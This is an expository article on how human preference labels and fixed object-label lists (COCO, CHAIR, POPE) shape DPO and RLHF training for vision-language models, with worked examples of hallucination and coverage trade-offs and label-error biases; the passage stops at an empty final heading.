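# Limits of human preference annotation as a source of alignment feedback

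## What is human preference annotation, and how does it become a training signal?

Human preference annotation is the practice of asking people to judge an AI model's outputs, so that developers can train the model towards the outputs people judge better. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it on good example answers, and then collect human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides this last stage, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into collecting feedback, fitting a second model that imitates the feedback, and adjusting the language model until its outputs score well with that second model. RLHF is appealing partly because people can often judge an answer that they could not easily have written.

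A preference judgement contains less information than the texts it compares. An annotator who reads two descriptions of a photograph and picks one supplies a single bit of information, however much she noticed while reading.

### What annotators record

The most common format is a comparison. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and human labellers choose the one they prefer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. The pair doesn't record the reason for the choice, which may be accuracy, an assertive tone, or typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. It usually doesn't record disagreement either. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference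 datasets either use one annotator per example or merge several verdicts into one label. Earlier work they cite found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain error. According to Xu and colleagues, ratings on a scale keep more of the nuance.

Annotators provide more information when they correct an answer than when they only judge it. The guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark project on errors in answers about images, tell annotators to highlight only the smallest stretch of text that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. Developers can turn corrections into preference pairs in which the corrected answer is preferred to the original. Because the two texts are otherwise identical, the pair shows where the error was.

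Annotators can also work without model output, by marking what a photograph contains. COCO, a collection of 328,000 everyday photographs, is the standard example. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire et al., 2014) used a fixed list of 91 object categories, sorted into 11 families such as animals and vehicles. A worker took one family at a time, said whether the photograph showed anything from it, and if so dragged an icon for each category present onto one instance of it. Eight workers checked each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it, because the team wanted to miss as little as possible and could remove false marks later.

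A fixed set of categories like this is a label list, and its designers choose which categories to include. Lin and colleagues wanted objects with clear outlines, so they left out sky, street and grass.

### From one choice to a changed model

Suppose an annotator has preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for the prompt $x$. To learn from that, developers need an assumption about how choices arise, and most borrow the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

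$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 0 means either answer is equally likely to win, a gap of 1 means the better answer wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means it wins 95% of the time. Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. If the reward model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, the loss on that pair is about 0.31; if it scores the winner 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that Bradley-Terry gives the probability that one answer beats another, but not how much better it is. The data records a losing answer in the same way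 whether it has one wrong word or is nonsense.

The reward model then takes the annotator's place. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model $\pi$ (the "policy") to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is only accurate near the sort of answers it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model may collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

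$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. So the smaller $\beta$ is, the further the rewards move the model from where it started.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer that nobody can afford to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model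 itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Each training step then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. $\beta$ sets how far the model must move from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For 95% confidence in the winner, the difference between the two logarithms must reach about 6 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 15 at $\beta = 0.2$. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in image descriptions, where models trained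 at 0.2 invented fewer objects than those trained at 0.5, but also named fewer of the real ones.

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the same objective as RLHF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods optimise different objectives when the reference model favours the losing answer so heavily that the best policy under RLHF still favours it. That policy raises the log-odds of the winner over the loser by the reward gap divided by $\beta$. With a reward gap of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift is 5, so log-odds of −6 become −1 and the loser is still about 2.7 times as likely as the winner. The claim that the objectives differ seems stronger than the algebra requires, since $Z(x)$ cancels wherever the reference model starts. But DPO does measure improvement over the reference model, so its loss can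 fall while the worse answer remains more probable.

DPO in this form trains on a fixed set of pairs, while on-policy training uses answers that the current version of the model has just produced. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) outlines one on-policy method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to one prompt, eight in that paper, and each answer receives a single score that applies to every word in it. Comparing the scores within the group determines which answers become more likely.

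### Three ways for a label to be incomplete

In a hypothetical photograph of a park, a woman sits on a bench with a dog at her feet, a bicycle to one side, a backpack partly visible under the bench and a lamp post behind her. The annotators' list of objects includes person, bench, dog, bicycle, backpack and frisbee, and they marked the first four. A vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and answers in text) describes the scene as a woman on a bench with her dog, a backpack under the bench, a lamp post behind them and a frisbee on the grass.

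The lamp post is real, but the label list is too short to include a category for it. Even the most careful annotator could not have recorded it, and a score based only on the list will not account for it.

The backpack is also real, and the list has a category for it, but the annotators overlooked it, so its label is missing. Long and colleagues trace this problem to datasets that record only what is present, where a blank may mean either "absent" or "nobody marked it". A scoring program that treats every blank as "absent" will count the backpack as an error.

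Even if the invented frisbee is the answer's only fault and the labels are otherwise perfect, a single verdict on the whole answer also penalizes the correct mentions of the woman, the bench and the dog. This happens in DPO because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its words, so training against the losing answer pushes down the entire sum. Deciding which parts of an answer should receive the reward or penalty is called the credit assignment problem, and a single verdict doesn't help solve it.

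These problems need different fixes. Adding categories would cover the lamp post, and more careful marking would fix the backpack error. Neither would keep the dog from being penalized along with the frisbee, because that requires finer-grained scoring.

### Counting invented and omitted objects

The frisbee is an object hallucination: the model has named an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the usual measure, CHAIR. Its per-object version, CHAIR-i, is the hallucination rate:

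$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}$$

Both counts include only objects on the label list. Rohrbach and colleagues used 80 COCO categories and a table of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. In one of their examples, a caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench. The caption mentions three listed objects, one of them false, and scores 0.33. The park description mentions five listed objects (person, bench, dog, backpack, frisbee), and the labels lack two of them, so its rate is 40%. Checked against the park itself, the rate would be 20%, because only one of the five objects was absent.

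Coverage looks at the same answer from the other side. It is the share of the objects labelled as present that the answer names:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{|\{\text{objects mentioned}\} \cap \{\text{objects labelled present}\}|}{|\{\text{objects labelled present}\}|}$$

The park description names three of the four labelled objects, omitting the bicycle, so its coverage is 75%. A model that wrote only "a woman" would have a perfect hallucination rate of zero but cover only 25% of the objects, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

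Papers calculate the hallucination rate in different ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, a benchmark of 1,004 images, compute the rate for each answer and average the results, while Long and colleagues pool the objects from all answers first. If one answer has one false object out of two and another has eight objects, all real, averaging gives 25% and pooling gives 10%. Some papers also report the share of answers with at least one hallucination, and models can rank differently on that measure. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4V had a lower hallucination rate than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but hallucinated at least once in more of its answers (30.7% against 23.6%). It also covered far more of each image (67.1% against 49.4%), which gave it more chances to hallucinate.

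All of these figures come from caption tests, which score a free description, and they change with the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models for "a short caption" of COCO images and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's average answer grew from 64 to 91 words, and its hallucination rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. They therefore proposed POPE, a yes/no test with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half of them about objects that are present and half about objects that are not. This removed the effect of length but showed that LLaVA tended to answer yes. When they picked the absent objects at random, it answered yes to over 95% of the questions and was right 54% of the time.

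A yes/no test checks whether a model can correctly say if an object named in the question is present. A caption test also depends on which objects the model mentions unprompted, so two models can score alike on one test and differently on the other. In Wang and colleagues' caption test, CogVLM and Qwen-VL had almost the same hallucination rate, 5.6% and 5.5%. When asked directly about absent objects, CogVLM correctly answered no 73.3% of the time and Qwen-VL 83.5%.

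### Preference pairs that no person compared

A program that can compute a hallucination rate can also choose the preferred answer, because the DPO loss doesn't depend on who or what made the choice. *β-DPO* (2024) defines the source of the preference as either a human annotator or a language model. Long and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, to annotate answers for the DPO-type methods in their comparison. Compagnoni and colleagues used neither for their method, CHAIR-DPO, which applies a rule to the output of an object detector and prefers the answer with the lower hallucination rate. People still shape such data by listing the objects and choosing the rule, but no one reads the two answers and chooses between them.

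Compagnoni and colleagues justify the substitution by arguing that people reasonably prefer answers without hallucinations. That is probably right as a rough generalisation, and Rohrbach and colleagues cite a captioning contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than specificity. But they also cite a study in which visually impaired users of automatic captions disagreed about whether coverage or correctness mattered more. Ranking captions only by hallucination rate puts correctness first for all of them. It would place "a woman on a bench" above a fuller description that correctly added a dog and a bicycle but also mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there, even for a user who would accept that error to learn about the dog.

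## How does a fixed list of labels decide which answer counts as better?

A program that ranks two descriptions of a photograph by hallucination rate needs a list of words that name objects and a record of which of those objects the photograph contains. In much of the research on image descriptions, both are based on COCO, the image collection that Lin and colleagues labelled in 2014.

### Eighty categories

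When Rohrbach and colleagues built CHAIR in 2018, they kept the 80 COCO categories that appeared in a contest for outlining objects and left out the other 11. The only reason they gave was that this made the analysis easier.

To score a caption, a program splits it into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in the synonym table. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* that the table maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" to "dog" because otherwise a model that wrote "dog" would be marked wrong whenever the human caption said "puppy". Rohrbach and colleagues also handled two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" isn't counted as a dog. The table makes the measure coarser, though, because a model that calls a poodle a chihuahua isn't penalized and one that names the breed correctly gets no extra credit.

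The program then needs a list of what is really in the photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues combined two sources, COCO's object labels and the captions people had written for the same images. Captions alone would miss many objects, because people leave out much of what they see. The object labels had a different problem, most clearly with "dining table". COCO's annotators marked dining tables, but people writing captions also say "table" when they mean a coffee table or a side table. With the object labels alone, a model that correctly mentioned a coffee table could be counted as hallucinating a dining table. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, and that most of the extra hallucinations were not real.

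Even with both sources, nearly every model hallucinated dining tables more than any other object. The paper attributes this to habits of language, since "sitting" and "on top of" often come just before a table. That's plausible, but dining tables also had the least reliable labels, so some of the tables counted as hallucinations may have been real.

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR to catch errors that existing scores missed. Developers often trained captioning models to maximise CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. Training the TopDown model this way raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr's correlation with those ratings was 0.28, and adding CHAIR raised the correlation to 0.32.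 They therefore recommended using CHAIR alongside the similarity scores, and called for further measures to count important objects that captions missed.

CHAIR outlasted the models it was built for, which wrote captions of about nine words. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) still called it the prominent measure of object hallucination while proposing a replacement without a fixed vocabulary. The OECD lists it in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. By 2025 researchers were also using it to choose training data.

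### How CHAIR-DPO picks a winner

CHAIR-DPO, the method of Compagnoni and colleagues, turns the measure into preference pairs in five steps:

1. The program takes an image and a conversation about it from LLaVA-Instruct-665k, a public training set, and cuts the conversation off at a random point. It ignores the reference answer, and the model that is going to be trained writes two new answers.
2. An object detector scans the image and returns the COCO categories it finds. The program treats these as everything the image contains.
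3. The program finds the COCO objects in each answer, using CHAIR's own synonym table, and calculates each answer's hallucination rate.
4. The answer with the lower rate becomes the preferred one. If the rates are equal, the program discards the pair.
5. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Compagnoni and colleagues also used the measure to choose the final model. They kept whichever version had the lowest hallucination rate on 500 held-out examples, without considering coverage.

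CHAIR-DPO takes its label list from COCO, but a detector applies the labels instead of people. It also lacks the human captions that supplemented the object labels in the original measure, which were one of that measure's safeguards. If the detector doesn't report a coffee table as a dining table, an answer can be ranked lower for correctly mentioning the table.

CHAIR-DPO also counts every mention of an object, so naming an absent chair twice counts as two errors. Repeated mentions of real objects count too, and they lower the hallucination rate. An answer that mentions one absent chair and one real dog has a rate of 50%, but if it mentions the dog three times, the rate drops to 25%. The second answer would count as better, although it contains no more information than the first.

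### What an unlisted object is worth

In a hypothetical photograph of a harbour, a man is mending a fishing net next to some lobster traps, with a boat, a dog and a bird nearby and a lighthouse behind him. The detector correctly finds the person, boat, dog and bird. The list has no categories for nets, lobster traps or lighthouses.

| Caption | Listed objects named | Of these, false | Hallucination rate |
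|---|---|---|---|
| A man stands by a boat with a dog and a bird. | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| A man mends a net by some lobster traps, below a lighthouse. | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| A man stands by a boat with a dog, a bird and an umbrella. | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| A man mends a net by some lobster traps and an umbrella, below a lighthouse. | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| A man with an umbrella. | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The first two captions are both accurate, but the second describes much more of what is going on. They tie at 0%, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

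The next two captions add an umbrella that isn't there, so each names four real things and one false one. The caption about the boat scores better because all four of its real things are on the list. The other caption's net, traps and lighthouse aren't on the list, so its rate is 50%, the same as it would be for "a man with an umbrella".

Unlisted errors have no effect either. If the second caption put a windmill where the lighthouse is, its rate would still be 0%.

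For listed objects, the formula shows when an extra mention helps. Suppose an answer already mentions $m$ listed objects, of which $h$ are false, and the model adds another that has a probability $q$ of being false. The expected hallucination rate falls only if

$$\frac{h+q}{m+1} < \frac{h}{m} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q < \frac{h}{m}$$

Adding an object lowers the expected error rate only if the object is less likely to be false than the answer's current rate, $h$. If one in ten of the objects already mentioned is false, the new one must be more than 90% likely to be correct. If the answer has no errors so far, then $h = 0$, and any doubt about the new object raises the expected rate, while leaving it out keeps the rate at zero. Training therefore favors removing uncertain objects, but only if they're on the list.

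### Nearly nine-tenths of the data are ties

In step 4, Compagnoni and colleagues cut about 665,000 examples to 70,000 for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 77,000 for another, LLaVA-MORE-8B. They discarded ties because the program would otherwise have to pick the winner at random, which would add noise.

That's a sensible reason to discard ties, but a tie means only that the two answers had the same hallucination rate, not that they were equally good. This happens whenever neither answer names a listed object that the detector failed to find. Two answers can tie even if one gets the colour of a car wrong, misreads a sign or miscounts the dogs. Many questions in a general conversation about an image don't depend on the 80 categories. One question in Compagnoni and colleagues' illustration is what sport someone is playing, and the answer "soccer" contains no listed object. For an answer like that,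 the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which their description of the method doesn't cover.

Because the filter keeps only pairs whose hallucination rates differ, at least one answer in every remaining pair has an apparent hallucination. The training data therefore never includes a pair where both answers are free of apparent hallucinations and the fuller one is preferred. A fuller answer can still be preferred when both contain errors, because mentioning more real objects lowers its hallucination rate.

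Compagnoni and colleagues tested the filter by also training on all the data, ties included. On AMBER, Wang and colleagues' benchmark, filtering lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 3.4% to 3.0% at $\beta = 0.2$, but coverage also fell, from 48.4% to 46.6%. Filtering lowered both numbers for both models at every setting of $\beta$.

It's not clear that filtering improved the trade-off between hallucination and coverage. LLaVA-MORE-8B had a hallucination rate of 2.9% both with the filter at $\beta = 0.3$ and without it at $\beta = 0.2$. Coverage was slightly higher without the filter, at 50.1% against 49.4%. The filter seems to have much the same effect as a lower $\beta$, pushing the model further in the same direction. Its clearest advantage is that training is much faster with a tenth of the data.

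### Fewer invented objects, and fewer real ones

The main results on AMBER, with the filter on, were:

| Model | $\beta$ | Hallucination rate | Answers with a hallucination | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | before CHAIR-DPO | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| | 0.5 | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| | 0.3 | 3.2% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| | 0.2 | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | before CHAIR-DPO | 8.1% | 38.4% | 53.2% |
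| | 0.5 | 3.4% | 17.1% | 50.7% |
| | 0.3 | 2.9% | 14.7% | 49.4% |
| | 0.2 | 2.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% |

At $\beta = 0.2$, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with at least one hallucinated object fell by more than half, while coverage fell by 5.1 percentage points. Lowering $\beta$ reduced coverage at every step, except that LLaVA-MORE-8B's coverage was slightly higher at 0.2 than at 0.3.

In a set of images with 100 labelled objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B would name about 52 of them before training and mention about 4 objects that aren't there. After training at $\beta = 0.2$, it would name about 47 and mention between 1 and 2 that aren't there. Training therefore removes roughly 3 false objects and 5 real ones from its answers. These counts are approximate because AMBER's published figures are averages over answers. By the same method, LLaVA-MORE-8B loses about one real object for each false one removed.

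The tradeoff is worst in the last part of the improvement, where lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 makes LLaVA-1.5-7B omit about 2 more real objects per 100 and removes only about half a false one.

A 2018 experiment shows that preventing a model from naming a false object can also make it omit a real one. Rohrbach and colleagues blocked a captioning model from naming any COCO object that wasn't in the image. Without the block, the model described one photograph as a cat on the ground with a frisbee. The frisbee was real, but the animal wasn't a cat. With "cat" blocked, the model wrote "a black and white animal laying on the ground" and didn't mention the frisbee. Across the test, the words after a blocked object changed 47.3% of the time.

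Compagnoni and colleagues' examples show something similar. LLaVA-1.5-7B described a woman painting a wall and added two other people and a chair, none of which were there. After training with CHAIR-DPO, the model left out all three and correctly added that she was wearing glasses. It also stopped mentioning a couch, which the paper's discussion doesn't list among the errors. Glasses aren't one of the 80 categories, so the preference rule can't have rewarded the model for mentioning them. Compagnoni and colleagues suggest that the method encourages attention to finer details like the glasses, but any increase in such details would be a side effect.

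The improvement looked bigger on tests built from COCO. At $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate fell by 74% on CHAIR-MSCOCO (from 13.9% to 3.6%, 500 images) and by 82% on Object HalBench (from 25.6% to 4.6%, 300 images), compared with 61% on AMBER. The tests average their results differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but sharing a label list with the training data may well contribute to the larger drops.

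Rohrbach and colleagues found a hint of this in 2018. Neural Baby Talk, a captioning model that used a COCO-trained object detector, hallucinated in 7.4% of its captions. Another model, whose detector was trained on a different dataset, hallucinated in 8.3%, although its captions were closer to what people had written. The researchers suggested that the shared categories might explain the difference.

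The results on the two COCO tests don't include coverage, so anyone looking only at those would see the benefit of CHAIR-DPO but not its drawback.

### Is it a good trade?

Compagnoni and colleagues argue that CHAIR-DPO strikes "a good balance" between hallucination and coverage, and contrast it with REVERSE, the method introduced in *Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). REVERSE trains a model to mark each phrase it writes as confident or unconfident. If the probability of the "unconfident" mark passes a threshold, the model goes back to an earlier point and tries again, up to 50 times. In Compagnoni and colleagues' comparison, REVERSE hallucinated in 10.2% of answers, against 14.7% for CHAIR-DPO at $\beta = 0.2$, but its coverage was only 26.9%.

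That comparison uses REVERSE's strict setting. Wu and colleagues also report a default setting, with a threshold ten times higher. Its coverage was 52.2%, slightly above the 51.0% they measured for the original model, but its hallucination rate was 6.0%, twice that of CHAIR-DPO at $\beta = 0.2$. So CHAIR-DPO looks better than strict REVERSE for most purposes, but the choice between CHAIR-DPO and default REVERSE depends on how much coverage matters.

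In the same results, MFPO, which extends DPO with a preference term for images, had a hallucination rate of 4.1% and coverage of 55.7%. Its coverage was four points higher than that of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR-DPO had fewer hallucinations and is simpler, since it needs only the model itself and an existing detector. But MFPO's result suggests that reducing hallucinations doesn't have to reduce coverage.

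Compagnoni and colleagues also checked whether CHAIR-DPO damaged the models' other abilities, and the results were mixed. At $\beta = 0.2$:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before → after | LLaVA-MORE-8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1474.3 → 1518.8 | 1531.5 → 1412.6 |
| MME, cognition | 314.6 → 375.0 | 353.3 → 335.4 |
| MMMU, college-level questions | 34.2 → 35.2 | 39.4 → 36.8 |
| Science-QA | 69.0 → 69.3 | 76.3 → 74.2 |
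| AI2D, diagrams | 56.4 → 54.7 | 61.8 → 59.0 |
| SEED, video questions | 42.0 → 39.8 | 42.4 → 43.8 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on four of these six tests, while LLaVA-MORE-8B got worse on five. The diagram test was the only one on which both models got worse. On SEED's video questions, their scores moved in opposite directions, so at least some of the changes are probably specific to each model.

Compagnoni and colleagues call LLaVA-MORE-8B's losses on other benchmarks "more than acceptable" given how much less it hallucinates. That seems fair for someone who mainly wants descriptions of everyday photographs, but someone who mainly uses the model to read diagrams would be trading a 2.8-point drop on AI2D, a diagram benchmark, for fewer hallucinated objects.

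## When is a correct statement scored as wrong because nobody labelled it?

CHAIR-i treats every unmarked object on the label list as absent, so it counts a correct mention of the overlooked backpack in the park photograph as a hallucination.

Naming a real object that has no category in the label list doesn't change the hallucination rate. Suppose a description names three labelled objects and one that isn't there, for a rate of 25%, and then adds one more real object. If annotators marked that object, the rate falls to 20%. If the list has no category for it, the rate stays at 25%. If the list has the category but nobody marked the object, the rate rises to 40%, because the object is counted as if the model had invented it.

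Coverage doesn't make up for the penalty, because it counts only objects labelled as present. Naming an unlabelled backpack has no effect on coverage.

Missing labels also make it risky to name objects that are plainly visible. With complete labels, an object that is certainly there is never counted as false. If 10% of real objects lack a label, such an object has a 10% chance of being counted as false. By the earlier formula for extra mentions, adding it to an answer in which fewer than 10% of mentions are counted as false makes the expected score worse.

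### Eight objects against three

In a hypothetical example, two captions of the same photograph are both entirely true. One names eight listed objects and the other names three different ones. Each object independently has a 10% chance of a missing label, all the other labels are right, and each caption mentions each of its objects once.

If $u$ is the missing-label rate, a true caption with $n$ listed objects is wrongly faulted at least once with probability

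$$1 - (1-u)^n$$

For the longer caption this is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. For the shorter one it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%.

CHAIR-i ranks the captions by the share of each caption's objects that lack a label. The captions tie with perfect scores 31% of the time ($0.43 \times 0.73$). The shorter caption wins about 42% of the time, nearly always because all three of its objects are labelled and at least one of the longer caption's eight is not. The longer caption wins the remaining 26%. It can win even when it has a missing label, because one missing label among eight objects gives a rate of 12.5%, while one among three gives 33%.

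If a program then drops the ties, as CHAIR-DPO does, the shorter caption wins 62% of the remaining pairs. Neither caption contains an error, so a fair rule would not favor the shorter one.

The result changes with the missing-label rate:

| Missing-label rate | Longer caption faulted | Shorter caption faulted | Shorter wins | Longer wins | Tie | Shorter's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
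| 1% | 8% | 3% | 7% | 3% | 90% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 14% | 29% | 14% | 57% | 67% |
| 10% | 57% | 27% | 42% | 26% | 31% | 62% |
| 20% | 83% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 9% | 55% |

With better labelling, fewer pairs get an undeserved winner, but the shorter caption wins a larger share of those that do. When missing labels are very rare, almost every pair with a winner is decided by a single missing label, and eight of the eleven objects it could affect are in the longer caption. The shorter caption's share of wins therefore approaches 8/11, or 73%. In real training data, many pairs also contain actual hallucinations, so missing labels decide a shrinking part of the data as labelling improves.

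The assumption of independence is the weakest one, because annotators are more likely to overlook small objects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) test how far missing labels could affect their conclusions in *CONCOR*, a benchmark for methods that reduce hallucination, by deleting 10% or 20% of COCO's object labels. In one version they delete labels uniformly, and in another they are more likely to delete the labels of small objects.

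The difference matters for captions because a longer caption often names the same main objects as a shorter one and adds smaller ones. Suppose the longer caption repeats the shorter one's three objects and adds five more. If every label has a 10% chance of being missing, the shorter caption wins 56% of the decided pairs. If the chance is 2% for the three main objects and 15% for the five extra ones, the average is still about 10%, but the shorter caption wins 92%.

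### Does the error average out?

When missing labels are random, the differences they cause between captions' hallucination rates average out over enough examples. In the original example, the expected rate is 10% for both captions, since each object has the same chance of being unlabelled. A benchmark that averages over thousands of answers would still overstate how much models hallucinate, but it wouldn't favour models that name fewer objects unless the extra objects were also harder to label.

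Comparisons are different because a preference pair records which answer won but not by how much. The shorter caption tends to win narrowly, with 0% against 12.5%, while the longer one wins less often but by more. These margins cancel out on average, but DPO doesn't use them. Collecting more pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the shorter caption's 62% win rate. By contrast, if annotators pressed the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, two equally good captions would each still win half the time.

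The bias is larger when an answer is scored only on whether it contains any hallucination. With a 10% missing-label rate, the shorter caption would win 78% of the decided pairs.

A rule that subtracts points for each apparent hallucination has a bias even on average, because the expected number of false faults is $nu$, or 0.8 for the longer caption and 0.3 for the shorter. Developers can offset this by also rewarding confirmed objects. If each confirmed object earns $g$ points and each apparent hallucination costs $p$, then naming a real object is worth on average

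$$(1-u)g - up$$

This is positive as long as $p/g < (1-u)/u$. At a missing-label rate of 10%, the penalty could be almost nine times the reward and the model would still gain by naming an object it was sure of. So missing labels don't necessarily teach a model to say less. They do the most damage when the score counts only errors, or when the training data keeps only the winner of a comparison between error rates.

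### How POPE uses COCO's blanks

The size of the effect depends on how many labels are missing. The best evidence comes from people who rechecked POPE, the yes/no test that Li and colleagues introduced. Its most common version uses 500 COCO validation images with at least three labelled objects each. Every image has three questions about objects that COCO's annotators marked, where the right answer is "yes", and three about objects that they didn't mark, where the right answer is supposed to be "no".

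There are three ways of choosing the unmarked objects. The random version draws them by chance from all the unmarked categories. The popular version takes those most frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version takes those that most often appear with the objects in the image. Each version has the same 1,500 "yes" questions and its own 1,500 "no" questions.

The adversarial version is meant to catch models that guess from context, for example by assuming that a dining table has chairs. But an object that usually appears with the others is also more likely to be present, so this method also tends to pick objects that are there but unlabelled.

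Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-annotate all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous:

| POPE's answer | Object visible | Object not visible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (same in all versions) | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 0.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 2.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 2.2% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

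Across the three versions, 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong. The original annotators had missed people in the background or behind glass, chairs partly hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in some coleslaw. Wrong "yes" answers were much more common. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. COCO's procedure may partly explain this, since a category initially counted as present if any of eight workers marked it.

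The 1.7% is the share of tested blanks where the object is present, whereas the missing-label rate in the caption example is the share of present objects that have a blank. The random version allows a rough conversion because it samples the blanks evenly. A photograph with five labelled categories has 75 blanks. If 0.3% of those are missing labels, the photograph has on average about 0.2 unlabelled objects in addition to the five labelled ones, a missing-label rate of about 4%. Counting the ambiguous cases as present raises the rate to about 19%. The lower figure is based on only four or five questions, so neither is precise, but 10% is a reasonable value for the example.

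### Corrected labels, different rankings

Neuhaus and Hein then scored 17 models on the corrected answers, leaving out the ambiguous questions. POPE's main measure is F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that it recognises. The rankings changed considerably:

| Model | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE | "Yes" answers on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
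| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 10 | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 1 | 46.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 12 | 52.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 2 | 43.7% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 4 | 41.2% |

Some of this movement is because the models' scores on POPE were close. Their F1 scores all fell between 85.7% and 90.1%, so small changes could move a model several places.

Missing labels probably weren't the main cause either. The answer key for each version of POPE had about 140 wrong "yes" answers and, on average, only about 25 wrong "no" answers. Models lost points for correctly denying that they saw a laptop and gained points for saying yes too readily. In the table, the models that rose after the correction had said yes less often than those that fell.

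Errors in the same set of labels can therefore bias scores in opposite directions. Wrong labels on POPE helped models that were quick to say yes, while missing labels in a caption score hurt models that name more objects. Wrong labels in a caption score would also let some real hallucinations count as correct, partly offsetting the advantage that missing labels give to shorter captions.

### When a model disagrees with the labels

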